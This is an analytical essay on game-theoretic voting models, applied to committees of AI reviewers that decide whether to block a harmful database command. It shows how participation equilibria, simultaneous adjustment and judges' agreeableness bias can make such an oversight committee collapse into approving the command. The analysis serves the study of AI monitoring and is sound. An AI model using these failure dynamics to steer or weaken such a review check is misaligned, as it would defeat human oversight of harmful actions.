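### Voters who may not estimate their influence at all

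People may have stated high probabilities because an experimenter asked for a number, and then decided whether to vote for other reasons. Intending to vote can also influence what people believe. Gerber and colleagues point out that people who already intend to vote may persuade themselves that the election is close.

Duty is the most familiar other reason to vote. Other voters may care about the margin without thinking about their own influence. Gerber and colleagues describe a model by Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni in which ethical voters follow the rule that would be best if everyone on their side followed it. Under that rule, people with higher voting costs should vote when the race is close but can stay home when their side is far ahead. Turnout therefore rises as races get closer, even though no voter considers whether a single vote will matter.

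Meir and Ghalme's model can partly accommodate such voters, because they allow *p*(*n*, *m*) to reflect motives as well as beliefs. The mathematics therefore requires only that people act as if they had estimated their influence from size and margin.

It does not cover people who ignore both. John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina proposed in 1974 that voters minimize their maximum regret. A reviewer that votes without changing the result has a regret of *c*, the cost of voting. A reviewer that abstains when its vote would have secured a win worth 1 has a regret of 1 − *c*. Voting therefore has the lower maximum regret whenever *c* is below one half, regardless of how likely the vote is to matter. On the database committee, every objector with a cost below 0.5 would vote, however large the committee and however lopsided the expected result. Together with the zero-cost objectors, they make up 35%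 of the committee, fewer than the 40% who favour approval.

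## Why participation settles near a tie

On the database committee, votes to block equal votes to approve only if objectors with costs up to 0.6 take part. Meir and Ghalme show that this break-even cost largely determines where participation can settle if perceived pivotality is weakly vanishing. This means that reviewers' sense of influence fades when they expect one side to lead but persists when they expect a tie.

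At this cost, the support functions for blocking and approving are equal:

$$s_A(c)=0.1+0.5c=0.4=s_B(c),\qquad\text{so}\quad c=0.6$$

Meir and Ghalme call such a crossing a pivot point. If every reviewer with a cost of up to 0.6 votes, each side has 40% of the committee, turnout is 80% and the margin is zero. At any other cutoff, one side leads. In a committee of *N*, the expected number of votes and the expected margin are

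$$n(c)=N\,(s_A+s_B)=\frac{N(1+c)}{2},\qquad m(c)=\frac{|s_A-s_B|}{s_A+s_B}=\frac{|c-0.6|}{1+c}$$

An equilibrium is a cutoff *c* for which *c* = *p*(*n*(*c*), *m*(*c*)). At least one equilibrium always exists. The estimate changes smoothly with the cutoff, and both lie between 0 and 1, so they must be equal at some cutoff.

### Why other cutoffs don't last

Meir and Ghalme's Theorem 8 concerns what happens to the equilibria as the committee grows. It assumes that perceived pivotality is weakly vanishing and never falls below *q* when reviewers expect a tie. It also assumes that the support functions cross only finitely often and have no infinitely steep stretches near a crossing. The theorem then makes two claims:

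- Every pivot point below *q* has an equilibrium just above it and another just below it, and both approach the pivot point as the committee grows.
- No equilibrium can approach any other cutoff, except zero.

To see why the second claim holds, suppose that participation could settle at a cutoff near 0.3 however large the committee became. At that cutoff, 25% of the committee votes to block and 40% to approve, a margin of 0.23 of the votes cast. This margin stays the same as the committee grows, so the reviewers' estimate of their influence falls toward zero. Eventually it drops below 0.3, and the reviewers with costs near 0.3 stop voting. The same argument rules out every other cutoff at which one side leads, except zero, where no reviewers with positive costs are left to drop out.

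The first claim follows from comparing the pivot point with a cutoff slightly above it, such as 0.61. At 0.6, reviewers expect a tie, so they estimate their influence at *q* or more in a committee of any size. If *q* is 0.8, some reviewers with costs above 0.6 want to join. At 0.61, blocking has a small lead, which in a large enough committee pushes the estimate below 0.61, so some reviewers want to leave. Somewhere between 0.6 and 0.61, the estimate must equal the cutoff, and that cutoff is an equilibrium. The same argument works for a cutoff closer to 0.6, such as 0.601, if the committee is larger, so the equilibrium can be as close to 0.6 as we like. The argument for the equilibrium below 0.6 is the same, with approval in the lead.

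The pivot point must lie below *q* because otherwise even an expected tie doesn't bring in enough voters. If *q* were 0.5, no objector with a cost above 0.5 would vote, so blocking could never get votes from more than 35% of the committee, and only the trivial equilibrium would remain.

The theorem also depends on each reviewer's estimate of its influence shrinking when one side leads. Suppose each reviewer judges its influence as if only 10 votes would be cast, whatever the true number. By the tie formula, participation on the database committee then settles at a cutoff of about 0.05, with 12% of the committee blocking and 40% approving. The cutoff stays there however large the committee becomes, so this is neither a near tie nor a trivial equilibrium.

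Two support functions may also coincide over a range of costs instead of crossing at one point. In that case, Meir and Ghalme find that the upper equilibrium approaches the top of the range and the lower one approaches the bottom.

For actual numbers we need a specific rule, so let the reviewers use the rule of thumb with α = 1, β = ½ and a cap of 0.8. Since the margin is the lead divided by the number of votes, this rule simplifies to

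$$p=\min\left\{0.8,\ \frac{\sqrt{\text{expected votes}}}{\text{expected lead}}\right\}$$

Solving for the cutoffs that reproduce themselves gives three equilibria at each of these sizes:

| Committee | Trivial equilibrium | Just below the pivot point | Just above the pivot point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.488 | 0.685 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.569 | 0.629 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.597 | 0.603 |

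In the committee of 10,000, the upper equilibrium has about 4,144 votes to block and 4,000 to approve. The lower one has 3,844 to block and 4,000 to approve, so the wrong side leads slightly. The trivial equilibrium has 1,125 to block and 4,000 to approve.

The vote count can therefore be a poor guide to the committee's opinion. At both equilibria, 60% of the committee favors blocking, but blocking gets 51% of the votes cast at the upper equilibrium and 22% at the trivial one. How often blocking wins at the upper equilibrium depends on the size of its narrow lead relative to the random variation in the count.

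### Which equilibria are stable

Suppose the committee of 10,000 is at the upper equilibrium and a few extra objectors vote. Blocking's lead widens, so everyone's estimate of their own influence falls, and the objectors with the highest costs drop out. If a few objectors leave instead, the lead narrows, those estimates rise, and others take their place. Either way, participation returns to where it was.

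Below the pivot point, where approval leads, an extra objection narrows the lead. Reviewers then feel more influential, and more objectors join. A small increase from the lower equilibrium therefore draws in more objectors until participation passes the tie and reaches the upper equilibrium. After a small decrease, objectors keep dropping out until participation falls to the trivial equilibrium. Ghalme and Meir compare this to markets in which a product becomes more attractive as more people use it, where an unstable equilibrium can also lie between two stable ones.

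Theorem 9 proves that the equilibrium just above a pivot point is stable once the committee is large enough. Meir and Ghalme take their intuitive notion of stability partly from Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), in which people join an activity once enough others have. They call an equilibrium stable if, after any small disturbance, the reviewers' best response moves participation back toward it. This condition concerns only the direction of movement, so participation gets steadily closer to the equilibrium if a few reviewers adjust at a time, but may overshoot it if they all adjust together.

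### When all reviewers respond at once

AI reviewers may well adjust together. Suppose that the committee votes on a long series of similar commands, and that before each vote every reviewer receives the previous expected turnout and lead. Each then applies the rule of thumb and decides afresh whether to take part. Meir and Ghalme don't work out this case, but we can do so by feeding each estimate back in as the next cutoff:

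$$c_{\text{next}}=\min\left\{0.8,\ \frac{\sqrt{5{,}000\,(1+c)}}{5{,}000\,|c-0.6|}\right\}$$

The numerator is the square root of the expected number of votes in a committee of 10,000, and the denominator is the expected lead. Let the committee start at a cutoff of 0.64, slightly above the equilibrium at 0.629:

| Vote | Cutoff | Votes to block | Votes to approve | Lead | New estimate of influence |
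|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 4,200 | 4,000 | 200 for blocking | 0.453 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 3,264 | 4,000 | 736 for approving | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.116 | 1,579 | 4,000 | 2,421 for approving | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 1,154 | 4,000 | 2,846 for approving | 0.025 |

By the fifth vote, the committee has practically reached the trivial equilibrium, where it is almost certain to let the command run.

Participation fell too far between the first two votes. Only about 56 objectors needed to drop out for the committee to reach the upper equilibrium, but 936 did, because every objector with a cost between 0.453 and 0.64 responded to the same 200-vote lead in the same way. That took participation below the lower equilibrium at 0.569, and from there each decline made the next one more likely.

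Granovetter and Soong (1986), in *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, derive a test for this kind of overshooting. In their model, people decide whether to buy a product after seeing how many bought it in the previous period. An equilibrium is stable only if a small change in one period's purchases causes a smaller change in the next, which means the slope of the response must lie between −1 and +1. A steeper negative slope can produce regular cycles or chaotic fluctuations.

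On the database committee, the slope at the upper equilibrium is about −22, so raising the cutoff by 0.001 lowers the next one by about 0.022. The slope gets steeper as the committee grows, reaching about −200 with a million reviewers. The committee doesn't settle into a cycle because its swings carry it past the lower equilibrium. With the cap at 0.8, almost every starting cutoff, including full turnout, leads to the trivial equilibrium. If all 10,000 reviewers vote, blocking leads by 2,000 votes, each reviewer estimates its influence at 5%, and most objectors abstain from the next vote.

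The result changes if only some reviewers reconsider before each vote and the others repeat their last decision. If a random 5% of the committee reconsiders each time, starting again from full turnout, the share of the committee voting to block falls from 60% to 58% and then 55%, and levels off after about 13 rounds at 41.4%, the upper equilibrium. If 20% reconsider each time, the share never settles and keeps swinging between about 39% and 43%. If half reconsider, the committee ends up at the trivial equilibrium.

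The upper equilibrium remains stable if no more than about 9% of reviewers reconsider at a time. This limit falls as the committee grows, to about 1% for a committee of a million, so requiring that only a few reviewers reconsider at a time is a demanding condition.

These calculations assume that reviewers respond to the expected count. If they respond to the actual count, chance alone can move the committee away from equilibrium. At the upper equilibrium, the expected lead is 144 votes, and the actual lead typically differs from it by about 90. After a lead of 234 votes, reviewers would estimate their influence at 39% instead of 63%. If they all acted on this estimate, the next cutoff would be below 0.569 and participation would collapse.

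### Do AI agents adjust together?

A group can sometimes settle down even when everyone adjusts at once. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, study players who all switch to their best response at the same time, in randomly generated games where their interests are sufficiently aligned. With two players and many possible actions, play soon alternates between two combinations of actions. With three or more players, simulations usually reach an equilibrium quickly. Unlike the reviewers, however, those players don't all react to a single shared total.

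In experiments, language models that do react to a shared total have overreacted and switched often. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), each player in a group of 2 to 17 chose a number, and the group tried to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learned whether their total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. When the total was off by 100, human groups corrected it by about 77 on average and groups of language models by about 139.

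In the larger human groups, 19% of players kept the same number throughout a game in which they learned the size of the error. No group of models had a player who did this under any condition tested. Maini and colleagues suggest that people who don't change their number make coordination easier for the rest, and the calculation with 5% of reviewers reconsidering shows the same effect.

The committee overshoots far more than the models do, although no individual reviewer overreacts to its own estimate. Correcting an error of 100 by 139 leaves an error of 39 in the other direction, so repeated corrections in that proportion would still reach the target. Maini and colleagues tested models that are now old, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that further training could reduce the switching, so their results don't show that current models must behave this way.

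The decision to vote more closely resembles the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. Each agent must decide whether to go without knowing what the others will do. Objectors face a similar choice above the pivot point, because voting becomes less attractive to each of them as more of the others vote.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested a version of this problem by having groups of three or four language models compete for a limited resource. Demand exceeded capacity 54% of the time with smaller models and 73% with larger ones, though other conditions also differed. In two of the set-ups, agents choosing at random with suitable odds would have exceeded capacity only 26% and 31% of the time. Mori and Johnson attribute this to the tendency of agents who reason alike about the same history to make the same choice.

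In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran a version of this game with ten copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They adjusted the capacity and the wording to keep the agents from all staying home, and attendance then swung back and forth. The group tended to do worse in this game when agents could see more of one another's past choices. Publishing who voted last time could similarly make members of a review committee more likely to react in the same way.

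Random variation between copies of a model can be too weak to solve the problem. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), copies of the same model gave matching answers 27% of the time when they were rewarded for differing, compared with 4% for people.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tried to make agents' choices more varied. In their game, 11 agents repeatedly chose between two sides, and the less crowded side won. When six of the agents ran the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, they did worse than the five that ran a weaker one. The researchers then gave each agent a private random number it could use to choose. The stronger agents' choices became less correlated in two of the three mixtures tested, but these agents did not regain their advantage, and few of their choices followed the number.

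None of these experiments involved a vote with costly participation, and most of the groups were small. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that AI reviewers will stagger their decisions without being told to. Differences in cost don't solve the problem either, since the objectors on the database committee have widely different costs and still overshoot when they share one estimate.

### Which equilibrium a committee reaches

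Meir and Ghalme's theorems identify the possible equilibria and show that the upper one is stable, but they don't predict which one a committee will reach. The trivial equilibrium is also stable, and both can exist in the same committee, with the same opinions and costs.

When participation adjusts gradually, where it settles depends on the initial cutoff. In the committee of 10,000, participation moves to the upper equilibrium if the cutoff starts above 0.569, and falls to the trivial equilibrium if it starts between 0.025 and 0.569. A committee that begins with everyone voting therefore ends up near the tie, while one that begins with few written objections stays at the trivial equilibrium. With a million reviewers, the threshold is 0.597, so a large committee must start almost at the tie or above it to reach the upper equilibrium.

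Granovetter and Soong describe the same dependence in a market. A new product starts with no buyers, so its sales tend to settle at the lowest stable level even if a higher one exists. A brief price cut could raise sales past the unstable point between the two levels, and the seller could then restore the old price and keep the extra customers. Temporarily reducing the cost of writing an objection could work the same way for the committee, provided that reviewers then adjusted gradually.

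Research on how voters learn gives some reason to expect low participation. *Learning in Elections and Voter Turnout* (Demichelis and Dhillon, 2002) analyzes a two-candidate election with costly voting and finds that only low-turnout equilibria are consistent with reasonable models of learning. The 2010 version adds that many of the other equilibria require voters to hold extremely precise beliefs, which real voters are unlikely to have. The upper equilibrium on the database committee is less fragile if reviewers adjust gradually, because the rule of thumb moves participation back toward it. If they all adjust at once, it too requires almost perfect precision.

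## When a near-tied vote is reliable and when it is a coin toss

In the database committee of 10,000, blocking leads by about 144 votes on average at the upper equilibrium, the one just above the pivot point. Chance typically moves that lead by about 90 votes, so blocking usually wins but sometimes loses. Both the lead and the random variation grow with committee size, so a larger committee's verdict is more reliable only if the lead grows faster.

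### Measuring the lead against chance

Count each vote for the leading side as +1 and each vote for the other side as −1. With *n* votes and a margin of *m*, the expected total is *mn*. The standard deviation of the total, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is close to √*n* when the margin is small. The expected lead is therefore *mn*/√*n*, or *m*√*n*, standard deviations. With many votes, the total closely follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, so

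$$\Pr(\text{leading side wins})\approx\Phi\left(m\sqrt{n}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean:

| Expected lead in standard deviations, *m*√*n* | Leading side wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 97.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The approximation works even for small committees. If 11 reviewers all vote and the margin is 0.2, *m*√*n* is 0.66 and Φ gives 0.75, the same as the exact jury formula. With 101 reviewers, *m*√*n* is about 2 and both methods give 0.98.

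When reviewers can abstain, the number of votes also varies by chance. Meir and Ghalme model this by having each member independently vote for one side, vote for the other or abstain. The extra variation makes no difference in the limit, where the ratio is still *m*√*n*.

If everyone votes, the margin *m* on the database committee stays at 0.2 as the number of reviewers *n* grows, so *m*√*n* grows without limit and the leading side becomes almost certain to win. At the equilibria near a pivot point, the margin shrinks toward zero as the committee grows. The leading side still becomes almost certain to win if the margin shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*, but the vote approaches a coin toss if it shrinks faster.

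The same test applies when everyone votes but larger committees have less accurate members. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, review extensions of the jury theorem, including one that allows the average accuracy *p* to fall toward one half as the group grows. The probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 if (*p* − ½)√*n* grows without limit. This is equivalent to the condition on *m*√*n*, because the margin *m* is 2*p* − 1 when everyone votes. By this approximation, a committee of 100 whose members are right 60% of the time is as reliable as 10,000 members who are right 51% of the time or a million who are right 50.1% of the time. In each case, the lead is two standard deviations and the majority is right 97.7% of the time.

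A majority's accuracy therefore need not approach 100% as the group grows, even if every voter beats chance. Paroush (1998), in *Stay away from fair coins*, gives an example. The best way to combine independent votes is to weight each one by the logarithm of that voter's odds of being right. In Paroush's group, the later members' accuracies approach one half so quickly that their weights together never exceed the first member's. No voting rule can then beat following the first member alone. If that member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right at most 80% of the time, however many people join. Paroush adds that a majority's accuracy can even fall toward one half as the group grows, although every voter beats chance.

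Paroush's majority stays unreliable because the newcomers are weak. All reviewers on the database committee are equally accurate, and the margin shrinks because objectors abstain.

### Slow, moderate and fast convergence

Meir and Ghalme's Theorem 10 applies the test to the equilibrium just above a pivot point. They measure how quickly the equilibrium cutoff *c* approaches the pivot point *c*\* by multiplying the distance between them by √*N*, where *N* is the size of the committee. The result depends on what happens to this product as the committee grows:

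| √*N* × distance from the pivot point | Meir and Ghalme's term | Chance that the leading side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Grows without limit | Slow convergence | Approaches 100% |
| Approaches a positive constant | Moderate convergence | Approaches a constant between 50% and 100% |
| Falls to zero | Fast convergence | Approaches 50% |

The distance can replace the margin because the two are nearly proportional close to the pivot point. On the database committee, the margin is (*c* − 0.6)/(1 + *c*), which is about (*c* − 0.6)/1.6 when the cutoff *c* is close to 0.6. In general, this near-proportionality holds only if the support functions have different slopes where they cross.

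Fast convergence therefore makes the vote less reliable, because participation approaches an exact tie so quickly that random variation outweighs the remaining lead. The theorem concerns only the side that leads at the equilibrium. That side is right on the database committee but could be wrong on another.

### The threshold for the rule of thumb

Theorem 10 doesn't tell us how quickly a particular committee converges. That depends on how its reviewers judge their influence. Suppose they use the rule of thumb, with the cap *q* high enough not to matter. At an equilibrium, their estimate must equal the cutoff:

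$$c=\frac{1}{m^{\alpha}n^{\beta}}$$

Solving for the margin and multiplying by √*n* gives

$$m=c^{-1/\alpha}\,n^{-\beta/\alpha},\qquad m\sqrt{n}=c^{-1/\alpha}\,n^{\frac12-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}}$$

As the committee grows, *c* approaches the pivot point, so the first factor approaches a constant. What happens to the lead, measured in standard deviations, depends on the exponent of *n*:

- If α is greater than 2β, the exponent is positive and the leading side becomes almost certain to win.
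- If α is less than 2β, the exponent is negative and the vote approaches a coin toss.
- If α equals 2β, the exponent is zero and the leading side's chance approaches Φ(*c*\*^(−1/α)), which is below 100%.

Meir and Ghalme's Lemma 12 contains the same calculation in terms of the cutoff, whose distance from the pivot point shrinks like *N* to the power −β/α.

Ghalme and Meir consider α = 1 and β = ½ a particularly natural choice, and it lies exactly on the threshold. The estimate of influence is then 1/(*m*√*n*), or one divided by the lead in standard deviations. With a pivot point of 0.6, reviewers near the cutoff must estimate their influence at about 0.6, which happens when the lead is 1/0.6, or 1.67, standard deviations. In a very large committee, blocking therefore wins with probability Φ(1.67), or 95.2%. One such committee in 21 reaches the wrong verdict, and adding more reviewers doesn't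 help.

This limit depends on where the support functions cross but not on their shapes. If they crossed at a cost of 0.3, the leading side would win 99.96% of the time, and if they crossed at 0.9, it would win 87% of the time. A low pivot point helps because participation settles there only if reviewers feel they have little influence, which under this rule requires a large lead. (Ghalme and Meir derive the same formula in the 2024 version but write that a higher pivot point makes the popular side more likely to win, which is the reverse of what follows from it.)

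### An error in the published paper

Meir and Ghalme reverse the threshold in one section of the published paper and in its summary table, where they write that α above 2β leads to fast convergence and a coin toss, and α below 2β to a reliable majority. This contradicts their own lemma. If α is greater than 2β, then β/α is less than one half, so the distance from the pivot point shrinks more slowly than 1/√*N*. They define this as slow convergence, and the majority is then reliable by Theorem 10.

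The rest of the paper agrees with the lemma. In the simulations, which set β at ½, the popular side's chance of winning rises with α and approaches a step at α = 1. Ghalme and Meir conclude in the discussion that the jury theorem holds when voters respond strongly enough to the expected margin. The 2024 version has a correct statement and proof, although they wrote the opposite in its abstract.

Because margins are below one, a higher α raises the estimate and so keeps more objectors voting after their side has taken the lead. This effect is easy to get backwards, because a strong response to the margin sounds as if it would make reviewers stop voting as soon as one side leads.

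### Reliability of the database committee

The next table gives the chance that the committee blocks the command at its upper equilibrium, with β = ½. The cap is now 1 instead of 0.8, so that it doesn't limit participation in the smaller committees.

| α | 100 reviewers | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.501 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.951 | 0.952 |
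| 2 | 0.98 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 1 |

In the first row, a larger committee does worse. With α and β both at ½, the rule simplifies to one divided by the square root of the expected lead in votes. Reviewers with costs near 0.6 will therefore vote only if that lead is at most about 1/0.36, or 2.8 votes. As a result, blocking's expected lead is about 2.4 votes in the committee of 100 and 2.8 in the committee of a million. Chance typically moves the count by about 9 votes in the smaller committee and 900 in the larger one.

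In the last row, all 100 reviewers in the smallest committee vote, because each believes its vote is certain to matter even when blocking leads by 20 votes. In the committee of 10,000, some objectors with high costs abstain, but the expected lead is still about 1,030 votes, or 11 standard deviations. In the committee of a million, the expected lead is about 34,000 votes, or 37 standard deviations. The verdict becomes more certain as the committee grows, even though the margin shrinks from 0.2 to 0.11 and then to 0.04.

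Larger committees can also do worse when everyone votes. Arrhenius and Markström study committees that share a fixed amount of working time. Suppose a committee has three hours in total, and a reviewer starts at 50% accuracy and gains 10 percentage points for each hour spent on the case. One reviewer with all three hours is right 80% of the time. Three reviewers with one hour each are each right 60% of the time, and their majority is right 65% of the time. A hundred reviewers would have less than two minutes each, and their majority would be right about 52% of the time.

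The margin in that example falls in proportion to 1/*n*, as in the first row of the table. Arrhenius and Markström find that dividing the time can help if working in a group speeds up learning. Three members can beat one who works alone only if they learn more than twice as fast. To do so for every time budget, they must learn more than three times as fast.

When α is below 1, the vote becomes a coin toss only in the limit, and a committee may have to be enormous to get close to it. Meir and Ghalme observe that the step in their simulations forms slowly, even with 100 million voters. If α is 0.9, the database committee blocks the command 84% of the time with 100 reviewers, 85% with 10,000 and still 74% with 100 million. For a committee of ordinary size, an α slightly below the threshold is therefore not much worse than one exactly on it.

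The equilibrium just below the pivot point follows the same formula, but with approval in the lead. With α at 1, approval wins there 98% of the time in a committee of 1,000 and 96% in a committee of 10,000. As the committee grows, approval's chance falls toward 95.2%, the same limit that blocking's chance rises toward. This lower equilibrium is unstable, so participation doesn't stay there.

The exponents also affect whether the committee reaches the upper equilibrium at all, and whether it stays there. The earlier calculations for 10,000 reviewers used α = 1. Repeating them for the other two values gives

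| α | Expected lead for blocking | Starting cutoff needed | Largest share of reviewers that can reconsider at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 votes | above 0.599 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 144 votes | above 0.569 | 9% |
| 2 | about 1,030 votes | above 0.348 | 25% |

The third column assumes that participation adjusts gradually. The last column shows how many reviewers can respond to the same expected count without making the upper equilibrium unstable.

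With α at 0.5, the committee must start almost exactly at a tie or above it, and no more than about 40 of its 10,000 members can reconsider at a time. With α at 2, it can recover from a much lower turnout, and a quarter of its members can reconsider together. But the upper equilibrium is still unstable if all of them reconsider at once, and the trivial equilibrium remains.

### When larger votes matter more

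A similar threshold applies when reviewers judge their influence accurately but care more about winning in larger committees, which in effect multiplies their pivotality by a growing factor *f*. If the lead is *k* standard deviations, so that *m* = *k*/√*n*, the tie formula for a large committee becomes

$$p\,f(n)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\;e^{-k^{2}/2}\,f(n)$$

Everything turns on whether *f* grows faster than √*n*, as Meir and Ghalme show in their Proposition 11:

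- If it grows more slowly, only the trivial equilibrium remains.
- If it grows like √*n*, the two effects cancel. The lead settles at a fixed number of standard deviations, and the leading side wins with a constant probability below 100%.
- If it grows faster, the lead in standard deviations increases without limit, so the majority is reliable.

If *f* grows like √*n* and reviewers at an expected tie act as if their influence were 80%, the lead widens until the factor *e*^(−*k*²/2) reduces that 80% to the pivot point of 60%. The lead is then 0.76 standard deviations, so blocking wins 78% of the time in a very large committee. Blocking would win 92% of the time if every reviewer cared twice as much about winning, and 99% of the time if they cared ten times as much.

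Meir and Ghalme point out that no choice of *f* produces a coin toss at a nontrivial equilibrium. At the threshold, though, the result can come close. If reviewers at an expected tie acted as if their influence were 61%, barely above the pivot point, blocking would win only 57% of the time.

Above the threshold, reliability improves slowly, because *k*² grows only with the logarithm of *f*(*n*)/√*n*. If the stakes grow in proportion to the number of votes (*f*(*n*) = *n*), the committee of 10,000 fails to block the command about once in 900 votes, and the committee of a million about once in 12,000. Participation could settle away from a tie only if the stakes grew exponentially. If they grew fast enough, everyone with a cost up to the cap *q* would vote, and the side with more support at that cost would win almost every time.

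### How much overestimation is enough

Both rules depend on whether reviewers with costs near the pivot point still want to vote when one side's lead has grown to *k* standard deviations. If they do, the lead can grow further. The majority becomes reliable if, for every *k*, these reviewers still want to vote once the committee is big enough. That is, reviewers' sense of influence must stay above the pivot point at margins many times larger than 1/√*n*.

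For the rule of thumb, the estimate at a lead of *k* standard deviations is

$$p=\frac{n^{\frac{\alpha}{2}-\beta}}{k^{\alpha}}$$

If α is greater than 2β, this grows with the number of votes for any fixed *k*, until it reaches the cap. If α is less than 2β, it falls to zero.

With 8,000 votes and a lead of three standard deviations, the leading side wins 99.9% of the time, and the true chance of a tie is about 0.01%. If β is ½, reviewers estimate their influence at 6% when α is 0.5 and 33% when α is 1. In both cases, objectors with costs near 0.6 stop voting, so the lead can't stay that large. When α is 2, the estimate reaches the cap of 100% and these objectors keep voting.

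A reliable majority thus requires a larger error from reviewers whose stakes are fixed. At the upper equilibrium of the committee of 10,000, the least committed objectors who still vote believe the following about their influence:

| α | Perceived pivotality | True pivotality | Blocking wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.9% | 51% |
| 1 | 63% | 0.25% | 94% |
| 2 | 81% | below 1 in 10²⁷ | nearly 100% |

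In the first row, reviewers overestimate their influence by a factor of nearly 70, which brings thousands of objectors back but doesn't make the verdict reliable. In the last row, almost every objector who takes the effort to write a case could have abstained without changing the verdict, but if they all recognized this and abstained, the command would run.

Duffy and Tavits's experiment can't show which side of the threshold people are on, because every group had 20 members. If people greatly overestimate their influence in a group that small, the majority verdict in a large group could still be either reliable or a coin toss. To estimate α and β, researchers would have to ask people about their influence in groups of different sizes and at different expected margins.

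## Whether the winning side is the correct side

When overestimated influence makes a majority reliable, the side that leads at the equilibrium almost always wins. That side is also the correct one if three more things are true:

1. Most reviewers favour the correct verdict.
2. The side that leads among those who vote also leads among all reviewers.
3. The committee reaches an equilibrium where this is so.

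The first of these holds by assumption in the database example, since 60% of its reviewers favour blocking a harmful command. The other two depend on which reviewers find it easy to vote.

### Majority opinion and truth

Meir and Ghalme introduce A as the better alternative by some criterion chosen in advance, and assume that each voter favours A with probability above one half. After that, their mathematics uses only the two support functions and not the criterion, and the 2024 version uses "better" and "popular" interchangeably. If 60% of reviewers favoured running the destructive command, every theorem would still hold, and the conditions that normally make a majority reliable would lead this committee to the wrong verdict just as reliably.

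Heese and Lauermann judge an election by what the majority would choose if everyone knew the facts. That choice can still be wrong, because some voters in their model are partisans, who prefer one option whatever the facts are. If 55% of a committee were partisans for approval, the majority would approve a harmful command even if everyone knew it was harmful.

The majority verdict of AI reviewers is most doubtful when the output under review is harmful. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges recognize correct outputs well but often miss incorrect ones, which it calls an agreeableness bias. Ordinary voting among the judges doesn't fix this, and the bias also limits how well it works to let a minority of judges veto an output. The paper's remedy requires information from outside the vote, because it estimates the bias from outputs already known to be right or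 wrong and then corrects for it.

### Which side leads just above a crossing

If most reviewers are right, the majority-preferred candidate is the correct verdict. The proof of Theorem 10 assumes that A has more expected votes than B at the equilibrium, and in their discussion Meir and Ghalme call the winner the "(locally) more popular" candidate. In their abstract, they refer instead to the majority-preferred candidate.

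The two descriptions agree when the support functions cross only once. At a cutoff of 1 everyone votes, so the majority side leads. If the functions don't cross between there and the pivot point, that side still leads just above the pivot point. But each further crossing reverses the lead, so the majority side is guaranteed to lead just above the highest crossing, but not just above lower ones.

Here is a committee with two crossings. Again 60% of reviewers favour blocking, the correct verdict, but the costs are different:

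| Reviewers | Share of the committee | Participation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Favour blocking, argument ready | 20% | 0 |
| Favour blocking, must investigate | 40% | evenly spread from 0.5 to 1 |
| Favour approving, no work needed | 10% | 0 |
| Favour approving, must fill in a form | 30% | evenly spread from 0 to 0.5 |

The support functions are

$$s_A(c)=\begin{cases}0.2 & c\le 0.5\\ 0.2+0.8(c-0.5) & c>0.5\end{cases}\qquad s_B(c)=\begin{cases}0.1+0.6c & c\le 0.5\\ 0.4 & c>0.5\end{cases}$$

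Blocking and approval tie at 1/6, with 20% of the committee each, and at 3/4, with 40% each. Blocking leads below 1/6 and above 3/4, and approval leads in between.

Let a million reviewers use the rule of thumb with α = 2, β = ½ and a cap of 1, which puts them well on the reliable side of the threshold. The committee has three stable equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Cutoff | Votes to block | Votes to approve | Turnout | Winner |
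|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.024 | 200,000 | 114,000 | 31% | Correct side |
| Just above 1/6 | 0.226 | 200,000 | 236,000 | 44% | Wrong side |
| Just above 3/4 | 0.789 | 431,000 | 400,000 | 83% | Correct side |

Every lead in the table is more than 30 standard deviations, so the winner in each row is practically certain. In the middle row, reviewers overestimate their influence, which reliably produces a majority for the wrong verdict.

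If participation adjusts gradually, the starting cutoff determines which row the committee ends up in. Any starting cutoff between about 0.084 and 0.712 leads to the wrong verdict. With 10,000 reviewers, the trivial equilibrium doesn't exist, because each reviewer estimates its influence at 16% even when it expects only the zero-cost members to vote. Approvers with low costs therefore vote too, which narrows blocking's lead and raises every reviewer's estimate of its influence further. Every starting cutoff below about 0.63 then leads to the wrong verdict.

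The outcome also depends on the cap *q*. If reviewers never put their influence above 60%, even when they expect a tie, nobody with a cost above 0.6 votes. Blocking then gets at most 28% of the committee, which is less than approval's 40%, so the equilibrium near 3/4 disappears. A committee of a million that begins with full turnout and adjusts gradually instead settles just above 1/6, with the wrong side ahead. The higher equilibrium survives only if reviewers put their influence above 75% when they expect a tie.

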